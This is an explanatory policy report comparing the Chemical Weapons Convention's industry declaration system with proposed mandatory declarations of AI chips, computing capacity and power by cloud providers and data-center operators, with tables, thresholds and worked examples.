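# Mandatory declarations by cloud providers and data-center operators on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention

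## What is being proposed, and what the Chemical Weapons Convention is

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its member governments collect yearly reports, called declarations, from chemical companies and file them with an international organization, which compares them and sends inspectors to some of the sites. Several groups of researchers have proposed similar declarations for the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that own or run large data centers would report what hardware they hold and, in some versions, who uses it and for what.

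No international regime of this kind is in force for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the field in April 2026 and found the international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Domestic and regional law goes a little further. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers and large cloud companies to report to the government, until a second order revoked it in January 2025. Both the Act and the 2023 order relied on figures the companies calculated themselves, and according to Ansari neither provided an independent technical means of checking them.

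### The chemical regime

The CWC entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. Each has agreed never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone, and to destroy any it owns. Four states are not members: Israel, which signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which never signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, administers the treaty. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, reports that members have destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they declared, and that the United States, the last to finish, did so in July 2023.

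A ban on chemical weapons also concerns companies that make plastics or ink, because many of the chemicals that go into weapons are "dual-use", meaning they have ordinary uses too. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, can be converted into mustard gas in a short chemical step. If governments destroyed their stockpiles and then ignored the chemical industry, a state could quietly build a new stockpile in commercial plants.

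The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 holds those with high potential as weapons and little or no industrial use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial use, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. According to NTI, an American nonprofit, the duties to declare and to accept inspection are strictest for Schedule 1 and lightest for Schedule 3. The treaty also covers "other chemical production facilities", plant sites that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals, because their equipment might be capable of making chemical weapons.

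All these obligations fall on states. Article VI of the treaty requires each government to identify and declare the relevant activities and facilities on its territory, and national law passes the duty on to firms. In the United States this took an act of Congress in 1998 and Commerce Department regulations. A firm reports to its own government, where an office called the National Authority assembles the country's declaration and submits it to the OPCW. The OPCW then inspects some of the declared sites, and by the end of August 2025 it had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries.

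The system can fail at its first step if a state has not passed the laws needed to implement the treaty. The OPCW wrote its paper for a Middle East conference of 24 states. Of these, 14 had comprehensive implementing legislation, five had partial legislation and five had none, including two that are not parties to the treaty.

A declaration can also be false. Syria joined in 2013, and an international mission oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents that it had declared. The OPCW was never able to confirm that the declaration was complete, and it later documented numerous chemical attacks in the country. The treaty addresses such suspicions through challenge inspections, which any member can demand in any other member at short notice, although none ever has. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection.

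The OPCW published a report on AI in March 2026. It was concerned that AI tools might help people design and make toxic chemicals. But it has no authority over the AI industry. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the OPCW cannot compel a company to submit its model evaluations for outside review.

### Declaring, licensing, inspecting and disclosing

The AI proposals combine several duties that are easy to confuse. To declare is to report a fact to an authority. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean simply self-reported. A plastics maker that declares its phosgene needs no permission to keep making it, whereas an activity that requires a license is unlawful until an official approves it.

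In an inspection, officials visit a site and compare what they find with what the firm or state has reported. Inspections usually follow declarations, because inspectors need a claim to test. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) uses the same order for AI, with inspectors visiting declared data centers to check their computing power.

Chemical declarations go to governments and the OPCW, not to the public or a firm's competitors. Baker and colleagues likewise treat public disclosure of a company's most advanced models, and of the computation that went into them, as a separate rule that states could adopt or not.

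### Computing power as the thing to declare

Developers create an AI model through a training run, in which a learning procedure processes a very large body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training runs use AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic involved, and the largest runs need many thousands of them networked together in a data center. Similar chips then run copies of the finished model for its users.

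The proposals generally measure hardware capacity as a speed, in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), and the size of a training run as a total number of operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, which many authors use as a yardstick, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second at the precision they usually quote. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s would take 47 days to perform that many operations at full rated speed, or about three months at half speed, which is a more realistic assumption.

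One company may own a data center's building, another the chips, and a third may operate the site. The chip owner often rents the chips out, as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure do, which makes it a compute provider. Its customer, the tenant, may be a model developer or any other business. Google fills most of these roles itself. Compute providers already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw, largely for billing, as Ansari notes, but they cannot determine from those records what a customer's model can do. The operator of a chemical plant site normally knows both the plant and its products, so one declaration can cover both. In a data center, the relevant knowledge may be split between firms, so an AI regime would have to specify which firm declares which facts.

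The case for counting computing power comes largely from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). People can copy data, algorithms and trained models and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that a seller or a government can keep from a particular buyer. Large collections of chips occupy big buildings and draw a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A company can also report their capacity as a number. Finally, chips come from very few suppliers. According to Ansari, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced chips in 2023, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers.

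Baker and colleagues reached the same choice by elimination. Electricity is hard to hide, but most of it has nothing to do with AI. Algorithms for large-scale AI are specialized, but they are easy to hide because they take up almost no space. High-end chips are both fairly hard to hide and fairly specific to AI, so officials can monitor them without monitoring much else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explicitly compares AI chips with chemical weapons precursors and fissile material, as the physical input that states can control.

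There are serious objections. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Developers can increasingly split a training run across separate sites, and Ansari cites research in which this took a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips that earlier methods needed. Ansari also reports the sceptic Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would mean controlling computers in general. The concentration of suppliers may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. These objections weigh more against a ban on large training runs, which one hidden run could defeat, than against a register of large data centers, which would still be informative with some gaps.

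### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Chemicals can be weighed, and using them consumes them. If a plant made a hundred tons of a precursor, it must still have them, have sold them or have turned them into something else, and the figures have to balance. Chemical work also leaves residues, which the OPCW's designated laboratories can identify in samples. Computing doesn't use up chips. They can finish training one model and start on another the same day, and an inspector who counts them before and after will get the same number. Once the operator has deleted the files, there may be nothing in the building to show what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining how it is used.

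Chip time is the one thing that does run out, because a chip can perform only so many operations in a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an accounting method based on this limit, which adds up the declared and verified uses of a data center and compares the total with the most its chips could have done. The declared figures can still be inaccurate for innocent reasons. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may have actually taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

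Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, identify dual use as the problem, since sarin has no civilian purpose but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The CWC has dealt with the same ambiguity in phosgene since 1997, and this is manageable in part because phosgene is a substance whose quantities a plant has to account for.

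### The main proposals

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. Somebody has to report that amount, so nearly all of the proposals imply some form of declaration, though few spell it out. They more often cite nuclear safeguards than the CWC as a precedent, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) recounts that the OPCW was itself modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The CWC adds long experience with private companies, most of which have no connection with weapons.

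Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make the most direct use of the CWC model. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system through which governments could stop training runs above an agreed size. As counterparts to the CWC's annual declarations, they propose "mandatory declarations of data center infrastructure", quotas for chip production, and a global registry to which chipmakers would report their volumes, specifications and sales. A body like the OPCW would administer all of this. Cloud companies would have to establish who their largest customers are and what those customers intend to do, a duty that banks call know-your-customer (KYC). They do not specify what a data-center declaration would contain. They also claim that OPCW verification makes a covert weapons program difficult to maintain undetected, which is hard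 to reconcile with Syria's record, although they concede that enforcement has been weak against uncooperative states.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt work toward it. Each member would file a register of its chip clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available.

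These provisions amount to a declaration, but the rest of the draft is much stricter. Moving chips would require approval, mid-sized training runs would need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the largest runs would be illegal. The authors borrow the challenge inspection from the CWC and cite the American legislation of 1998 as precedent for binding private firms through domestic law. They add that a precedent proves only that states can put a measure into practice, not that it will work, and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

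Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, ask how one state could verify that another is following whatever rules on large-scale AI the two have agreed, but they do not propose a treaty. They adapt their framework from the IAEA's, and it begins with declarations. A government or company reports its large uses of computing power, and the other side then has to establish that the reports are true and complete. How much a government or company must declare depends on the rule. If states agreed only to cap the computing power each may own, declarations of ownership and a search for hidden clusters would be enough, because how the chips were used would not matter. Rules on how companies train or test their models would require declarations of use, which are far harder to check.

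In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a new inspectorate modeled on the OPCW, especially on the way it involves industry. Their first layer, however, would be continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, rather than declarations, with inspectors following up anomalies. They would have unusual readings trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments tend not to accuse a state backed by a great power. Such monitoring might also detect a data center that its owner never declared. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calls detecting this "dark compute" a critical challenge for AI agreements and examines whether a state could hide a training cluster on the seabed.

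## What chemical companies and governments declare each year

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify what a data-center declaration would contain, whereas the rules for chemical declarations set even the number of digits for most quantities. The binding rules are in the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US government publishes on its US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. National Authorities work from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), a non-binding manual that the organization revised in January 2022. These rules are in force for chemicals but do not apply to computing.

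### Which sites owe a return

Companies file declarations for each plant site, which consists of one or more plants run by one operator at one location, along with their shared laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. Whether a site must be declared depends on the chemical, the quantity and whether the site produced, processed or consumed it. Production means forming a chemical through a reaction. Processing changes it only physically, for example by purifying or diluting it, and consumption converts it into another chemical. Any of these activities can require a declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals, but only production can for the other categories. A company that buys a pesticide's active ingredient and mixes it for sale therefore has nothing to declare for unscheduled chemicals. Some such companies file declarations by mistake and are inspected unnecessarily.

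The table shows the annual quantities above which a site must file a declaration and those above which the OPCW may inspect it. The inspection figures come from *The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), a guide for American firms from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Category | What counts | Declaration threshold | Verification threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
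| Schedule 1 | Production | 100 g in total, or any amount if for protection against chemical weapons | The same: every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A: BZ | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A: amiton and PFIB | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
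| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, all unscheduled organic chemicals | Production | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |
| OCPF, one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

BZ is a drug that incapacitates people, amiton is a pesticide closely related to nerve agents, and PFIB is a poisonous by-product of making fluorine-based plastics. Factories normally destroy PFIB on site, but they still have to declare it.

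For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold (UK government, 2025). For Schedule 3 chemicals, it is a little under seven times. A site between the two thresholds must be declared to the OPCW but is exempt from routine inspection, so the OPCW can follow its growth before it becomes inspectable. Most OCPFs have no such interval, because producing 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals makes a site both declarable and inspectable.

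The thresholds also differ in the years they cover. A Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years or expects to in the next. A site that stops work therefore has to report no activity three years in a row before it can stop declaring. The Schedule 3 threshold applies only to the past year and the coming one, and the OCPF threshold only to the past year.

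OCPF rules exempt sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, including many oil refineries. The hydrocarbon exemption applies only to the site as a whole, so a refinery that starts making a few tonnes of some other organic chemical must add all its hydrocarbons to its total, which will then usually be far above 200 tonnes. Polymers don't count towards the total.

### Mixtures

Many industrial products contain a scheduled chemical in diluted form. The treaty's members have decided that a mixture needs no declaration if it contains 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 or Schedule 2 part B chemical. For Schedule 2 part A chemicals, the limit is 1 percent, but a site does not have to declare mixtures containing between 1 and 10 percent if its annual amount of the chemical is below the verification threshold. Unscheduled organic chemicals have no low-concentration exemption.

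If a mixture is above the limit, the company declares only the amount of the scheduled chemical in it. In the OPCW's example, an import of 100 tonnes of a product containing 40 percent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, counts as 40.0 tonnes. Quantities of scheduled chemicals are rounded to three significant figures, except in reports of Schedule 1 transfers. For example, a site that handled 5.379 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical reports 5.38 tonnes.

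Countries have not all used the same concentration limits for mixtures. In 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the United States exempted mixtures containing less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. If a foreign supplier had shipped 60 percent triethanolamine to an American buyer, the supplier's government would have declared the export, but the buyer would have had nothing to report. Such differences are one known cause of discrepancies between declared exports and imports. Governments are asked on the cover form for each annual declaration which concentration limits they have applied.

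### The calendar

Governments file a forecast for the coming year each autumn and a report on the previous year each spring. The deadlines below are for governments filing with the OPCW.

| Return | Schedule 1 | Schedules 2 and 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial declaration | 30 days after the treaty enters into force for the country | 30 days after entry into force | 30 days after entry into force |
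| Past year's activities | 90 days after year-end | 90 days after year-end | 90 days after year-end |
| Next year's planned activities | 90 days before the year starts | 60 days before the year starts | None |
| Changes | 180 days before a new facility opens or an existing one changes | 5 days before additional activity begins | None until the next yearly update |

In the initial declaration, Schedule 2 sites must give figures for each of the previous three years. The government must also list every site that made a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, however small the amount.

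Companies must file earlier than their governments because officials need time to check and combine the figures. The US Bureau of Industry and Security set company deadlines of 28 February for past activities and 3 September for forecasts. That left the US government about a month before its own deadline for past activities, normally 31 March. It had 30 days to submit Schedule 1 forecasts and 60 days for the rest. Since 2020 the OPCW has offered a web application that governments can use to compile declarations and companies can use to submit their data.

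Forecasts are useful to inspectors only if they are kept up to date. For Schedule 2 chemicals, governments must send an update at least five days before a site exceeds its declared tonnage by any amount, involves another plant, adds a chemical or produces outside its declared three-month window. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a site's tonnage needs updating only if it moves into a higher band. Governments make many of these updates late, and the OPCW often learns of the change from the next annual return or during an inspection.

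The treaty does not require governments to report an additional Schedule 1 chemical that a declared facility decides to make after the forecast has been submitted. This is an odd gap, because governments must give 30 days' notice of almost every transfer of Schedule 1 chemicals between countries, in any quantity, and 180 days' notice of changes to a facility. If inspectors find such a chemical, they record it as an "undeclared Schedule 1 chemical", and the government then has to declare it. The OPCW strongly recommends amending the forecast, but many governments do not amend it.

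### What the forms ask

The most detailed return comes from the "single small-scale facility", the one small plant that a state may run to make Schedule 1 chemicals. Its government must supply a written description, floor plans, an equipment inventory and the volume of the largest reactor, which may not exceed 100 litres. Other Schedule 1 laboratories must provide the description, but plans and inventories are voluntary. Each year every Schedule 1 facility reports how much of each chemical it made and consumed, for what purpose, and which scheduled precursors it used. It also reports the largest amount stored at any time and the amount left at the end of the year. Governments declare each international transfer individually, without rounding.

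A Schedule 2 site reports on five forms. The first (Form 2.2) gives its name, operator, address and precise location. On the next two, the site identifies each plant by building and states whether the plant produces, processes or consumes the chemical, and whether it also does other work. Form 2.3.2 then covers production capacity, which is the most of the chemical the plant could make in a year, based on test runs or, failing that, on the design. If a plant makes several chemicals, the company calculates the capacity for each as though the plant made nothing else all year. Declaring production capacity is the closest chemical equivalent to declaring a data center's computing speed, since both describe what the equipment could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

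Form 2.4 covers actual activity and requires exact tonnages for production, processing, consumption, imports and exports across the whole site. It also requires the site to state what products the chemical went into, which countries it exported the chemical to, and whether domestic sales went to other manufacturers, traders or somewhere else. It does not require customers' names. The forecast, Form 2.5, requires similar information, plus the periods of the year when the company expects to do the work.

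Schedule 3 sites give the same details of location and operator, but only the chemical's name, a code for its purpose and a production band:

- 30 to 200 tonnes
- 200 to 1,000 tonnes
- 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes
- 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes
- above 100,000 tonnes

The purpose code shows whether the site used the chemical as soon as it was made, stored it for later use on site or transferred it elsewhere. The forms have no fields for capacity, consumption or trade.

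An OCPF's return fits on a single form, Form 4.1. The company gives the address, codes for broad product groups, the approximate number of plants and one of three bands for total production: up to 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 tonnes. If any plant made over 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the company also reports how many such plants it has and which band each falls into. It does not have to name any chemical. The negotiators wrote the bands into the treaty text, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces.

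Declarations therefore require less detail for chemicals that are less directly useful for weapons, but this works less well for OCPFs. The treaty covers these sites because of their equipment, yet Form 4.1 does not cover equipment. A site with flexible machinery that could be switched to making a weapons precursor may have the same declaration as one that could make only a single harmless product. The OPCW also acknowledges that, with so little information, it usually discovers a wrongly declared site only when inspectors arrive.

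This is also the form most companies file. In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security counted about 600 declared and inspectable American facilities. About 75 handled scheduled chemicals, and roughly seven in eight were OCPFs.

### Named sites and anonymous totals

Every form described so far for Schedules 2 and 3 and for OCPFs identifies a particular site. For Schedules 2 and 3, but not for OCPFs, governments also file aggregate national data, which are annual totals for each chemical without company names. These totals cover production, imports and exports, and for Schedule 2 also processing and consumption. Governments break down imports and exports by partner country so that the OPCW can compare one country's exports with another's imports.

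The national totals include trade by businesses that never appear on a site form. A trading company may buy and sell hundreds of tonnes of a precursor without making, processing or consuming any. Under the OPCW's rules, a site that only imports or exports does not have to be declared. In the United States, such firms report their trade to the Commerce Department each year if it exceeds the declaration threshold. The department adds the figures to the national total but does not forward company-specific information to the OPCW. These firms are also not subject to routine inspection.

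Firms identify themselves to their own government, but the national totals it sends to the OPCW don't name them. British organizations, for instance, give their details in the first part of the form described in the UK government's *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals*. If the OPCW finds something wrong with a total, it has to ask the government, which can look up the firms behind it.

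National totals can also miss small traders. The OPCW applies the thresholds to a country's total annual trade in a chemical, but the American reporting duty applies to each firm. Ten American traders could each import 0.9 tonnes of a chemical with a one-tonne threshold. The United States would have to declare the combined nine tonnes, but none of the traders would have to report their imports. The government would need customs records or some other source to find them. OPCW guidelines let each government decide how to collect the data.

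For production of Schedule 3 chemicals, by contrast, governments declare only a range for each site but give the national total in tonnes to three significant figures. They therefore need more precise information from companies than they pass on about each site.

### One site through a year

Suppose an American company has a plant site with two plants. One makes thiodiglycol, the ink solvent, which is in part B of Schedule 2. The other makes phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, and pipes it straight into the production of a plastic. The company buys its other ingredients and the plastic is a polymer, so it does not have to file an OCPF return.

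In 2025 the site made 8 tonnes of thiodiglycol. It shipped 3 tonnes to Germany and sold the other 5 to an American trader, who exported 2 of them to Brazil. It also made 2,400 tonnes of phosgene. Under the deadlines in the Commerce Department's 2006 guide, the company files its 2025 figures by 28 February 2026. The trader separately reports its exports, which exceed the one-tonne threshold. The United States then has until 31 March to send the following to The Hague, assuming nobody else in the country makes or trades thiodiglycol.

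| OPCW form | What it contains | Company named? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 2.3 | Location and operator of the site and of the thiodiglycol plant | Yes |
| 2.3.1 | The plant produces thiodiglycol and does nothing else | Yes |
| 2.3.2 | Production capacity, say 15.0 tonnes a year | Yes |
| 2.4 | 8.00 tonnes produced and 3.00 exported, to Germany; some domestic sales to a trader | Yes |
| 3.2 and 3.3 | Location and operator of the site and of the phosgene plant | Yes |
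| 3.4 | Phosgene production of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, consumed immediately | Yes |
| 2.1 and 2.1.1 | US thiodiglycol: 8.00 tonnes produced and 5.00 exported, of which 3.00 to Germany and 2.00 to Brazil | No |
| 3.1 | US phosgene production by all companies together | No |

The OPCW can work out by comparing the thiodiglycol forms that someone other than the manufacturer exported 2 tonnes to Brazil, but not who. The manufacturer's site is open to inspection because its phosgene output is above 200 tonnes, though its thiodiglycol plant is not, since 8 tonnes is below the 10-tonne threshold.

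In June 2026 a new customer places a large order for thiodiglycol. The previous autumn's forecast for 2026 was 8 tonnes, and the company now plans to make 12. The US government must tell the OPCW at least five days before the extra production begins, and the higher figure makes the thiodiglycol plant inspectable as well. If the company also raises its phosgene output to 3,000 tonnes, no update is needed, because that amount falls within the band already declared.

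The company sends its 2027 forecast to the Commerce Department by 3 September, and the government files it with the OPCW by 2 November. The forecast gives a tonnage and the months of production for thiodiglycol, and only a tonnage range for phosgene. The OPCW never receives the site's exact phosgene output under the company's name. But if the company were the only American producer, the national total, which names no companies, would reveal its output to three significant figures.

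## Declaring data centers and their computing capacity

A capacity declaration would list which AI chips a data center holds and how fast they can compute, but not what anyone has computed on them. No international body collects such declarations. The European Union collects yearly reports on data centers' energy use, and the United States plans to. Officials in both places have faced some of the same questions, including which company should file and where one data center ends and the next begins.

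### What the return would contain

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a complete declaration form. It would give each government 120 days to register its chip clusters, including the network links between the chips. The closest existing company filing is an energy report, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires from data centers whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. The table compares both with the chemical declaration for a Schedule 2 site.

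| Item | Chemical return (in force) | Draft AI treaty (proposed) | EU energy return (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Address and precise location | Yes | Municipality |
| Owner and operator | Operator | Not listed | Both, with contact details |
| Equipment | Each plant and what it does | Chip types, numbers and serial numbers | Floor area, data storage and a performance score for servers |
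| Peak capacity | Tonnes a year | Follows from chip types and numbers | Server score only |
| Power | No | Not listed | Installed power and yearly energy use |
| Network links | No | Yes | Total bandwidth in and out, without destinations |
| Planned additions | Yearly forecast, with updates | 14 days' notice before chips move | No |

The EU's server score is a poor substitute for a chip count. Operators may look up the score using the part number of a server's central processor, they need to include only servers installed since mid-2024, and the reporting form has no field for AI chips.

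The draft treaty has no field for peak speed and doesn't need one, because the National Authority can calculate speed in the same way for all firms if they report chip types and numbers. The lack of company names is a bigger gap, because the international body would have to put every question about a cluster to the government, as the OPCW does with questions about national totals.

Chips are easy to keep count of because computing doesn't use them up. A site that starts the year with 25,000 chips, receives 8,000 and sells 2,000 must have 31,000 at the end. Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so a firm could not explain a shortfall by claiming that some had failed.

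For planned additions, the draft requires 14 days' notice of every transfer of AI chips, even within a country. The treaty's technical body must approve each transfer, which makes the requirement a license rather than a declaration. A declaration closer to the chemical model would include a yearly forecast of the chips on order and the months in which the company expects to switch them on. The company would update the forecast if its plans grew. This would give more than 14 days' warning and leave the decision with the company.

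### Which company files

The EU regulation makes the operator responsible for reporting and distinguishes three kinds of data center. An enterprise data center serves only the company that runs it. In a co-hosting data center, the operator provides both the building's services and the computers on which customers run their software. In a colocation data center, customers rent space, power and cooling and install their own machines.

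A colocation operator may not know what its customers have installed. The EU lets the operator collect their figures through an anonymous internal system and calculate the score for new servers from machines that account for 90 percent of those servers' power demand. The resulting data is accurate enough for energy statistics, but not for a register of chips. If a site with 100,000 H100s left a tenth of them out, the 10,000 missing chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in under ten days at half their rated speed.

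The draft treaty makes governments responsible for declarations but doesn't specify which firm supplies the figures. The most workable approach is to split the declaration between the data-center operator and the firms that keep their own AI chips there. The operator would report the site's location, power supply and network links, and name each of those firms. Each firm would then report its chips directly to the National Authority, citing the site's registration number. Landlords that neither run the site nor own chips there would not file, nor would customers that only rent computing time.

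Suppose one company runs a data center that houses 20,000 H100s owned by a second company and 5,000 owned by a third, and an AI developer rents all 20,000 from the second. If every company declared the chips it houses, owns or uses, the operator would report 25,000, the two owners 25,000 together and the developer 20,000. The national total would include 70,000 chips for a site that holds 25,000. Under the split return, each chip appears once. The owners also don't have to reveal their holdings to the operator, which may compete with them. If an owner fails to file, the National Authority will find its name on the operator's list.

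Leasing complicates this, because a finance company may legally own chips it has never seen. The duty to declare should therefore fall on the firm that controls the chips, meaning the one that can move them and decide who uses them. A company that owns and runs everything itself, as Google largely does, would file both parts of the return.

### What counts as one site

A chemical plant site has one operator and one location. Reporting under the EU regulation is also organized by location, and operators file separately for data centers in different places and for each data center on a shared campus. But a single data center may consist of a "group of structures", and the regulation provides no test for distinguishing one data center in five buildings from a campus of five data centers. If each building has 400 kW of equipment, the operator must file if the buildings count as one data center,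 but not if they count as five.

American bills try to prevent this kind of splitting. The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, a bill before the US Congress, would combine facilities on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" and cover them if their combined rated capacity or peak load exceeds 50 MW. It does not define "connected", which could mean connected by a road, a power line or a fiber-optic cable. H.R. 8033, a bill about who pays for the power grid, would combine everything behind a single point of interconnection with the grid, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. A campus with two 40 MW connections would then count as two facilities, each below that bill's 50 MW threshold.

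None of these definitions suits a training run that uses several campuses at once. Three linked campuses with 40,000 H100s each may work as one machine with 120,000, although no single return would list more than 40,000. To address this, the draft by Scher and colleagues treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

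The bandwidth test is both too broad and too narrow. Large data centers commonly have links much faster than 25 gigabits per second for ordinary traffic, so a literal reading would merge a cloud company's sites around the world into one cluster. Yet a slower link may be enough for training. At 25 gigabits per second, sending all the weights of a trillion-weight model, at 16 bits each, takes almost 11 minutes. The methods Ansari cites need about a hundredth of the bandwidth, which would cut that time to under seven seconds. The third condition covers training over slower links, but it depends on how the company uses the chips, which officials cannot see from the equipment.

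Declarations could accommodate more than one definition of a data center. Companies could file for each physical location, list the speed and destination of every private link to another declared site, and give a shared reference number to sites they have built to work together. The same declarations could then show what is in a particular building, which inspectors need to know, and the combined capacity of linked sites, which is needed to estimate the largest possible training run.

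### Converting between chips, speed and power

The capacity of 100,000 H100s is easy to work out:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Running all 100,000 chips would take roughly 140 MW. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts, which makes 70 MW for the chips alone. But every eight chips share a server with ordinary processors, memory and fans, and Nvidia rates its own version of that server at up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip. Cooling and electrical losses add about 10 percent at an efficient site, which brings the total to roughly 1,400 watts per chip.

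The next table compares this site with one that uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 newer chips. Each cabinet is rated at about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the same precision and draws about 120 kW.

| Measure | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 GB200 cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 72,000 |
| Peak speed | 0.99 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 182,000 |
| Power, with 10 percent for cooling and losses | 140 MW | 132 MW |

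The second site has fewer chips and uses less power, but it is almost twice as fast. A limit or threshold set in chips or megawatts would therefore weaken with each new generation of hardware.

Peak FLOP/s avoids that problem but depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises speeds that assume the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero, which doubles the figure again. A company could therefore truthfully declare the same chip at 989 trillion operations per second or at almost 4,000 trillion. Scher and colleagues exclude speeds that rely on this skipping and offer a second measure, total processing performance, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. For the H100 this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and almost exactly the same at 8 bits.

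H100-equivalents are easier to picture than powers of ten, but they have the same weakness. The draft defines one as either 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or a total processing performance of 15,824. These definitions can give different counts, so a treaty's drafters would have to choose one. For example, a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but ran eight times as fast at 4 bits would count as one H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed and two by total processing performance.

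Any measure of speed also leaves out memory, which limits how large a model a group of chips can hold. Scher and colleagues therefore set a second limit for their clusters, 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is the combined memory of 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so ten H200s would exceed the memory limit while counting as only ten H100-equivalents.

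Megawatts are the easiest figure to obtain but the least reliable guide to computing capacity. Cooling alone can considerably change how much power a site needs to run the same computers. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a draft EU label that would give its lowest grade to sites using more than 1.9 times as much energy as their computing equipment. At that ratio, 100,000 H100s would need 242 MW. Definitions also differ, since the EU threshold is based on installed equipment, while the American survey proposed in November 2026 would use the site's design capacity. A hall designed for 60 MW of computers but half full would count as 30 MW in the EU and 60 MW in the United States.

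Chip types and counts are the best primary data to declare, because officials can calculate all the other units from them and recalculate if the definitions change. Power is still worth reporting separately, because a site with 10,000 declared H100s and a 140 MW supply has either a lot of other equipment or a lot of room to grow.

### What energy reports collect

Of the rules discussed here, only the EU's are already in force. Operators first filed in September 2024 and must now file by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year.

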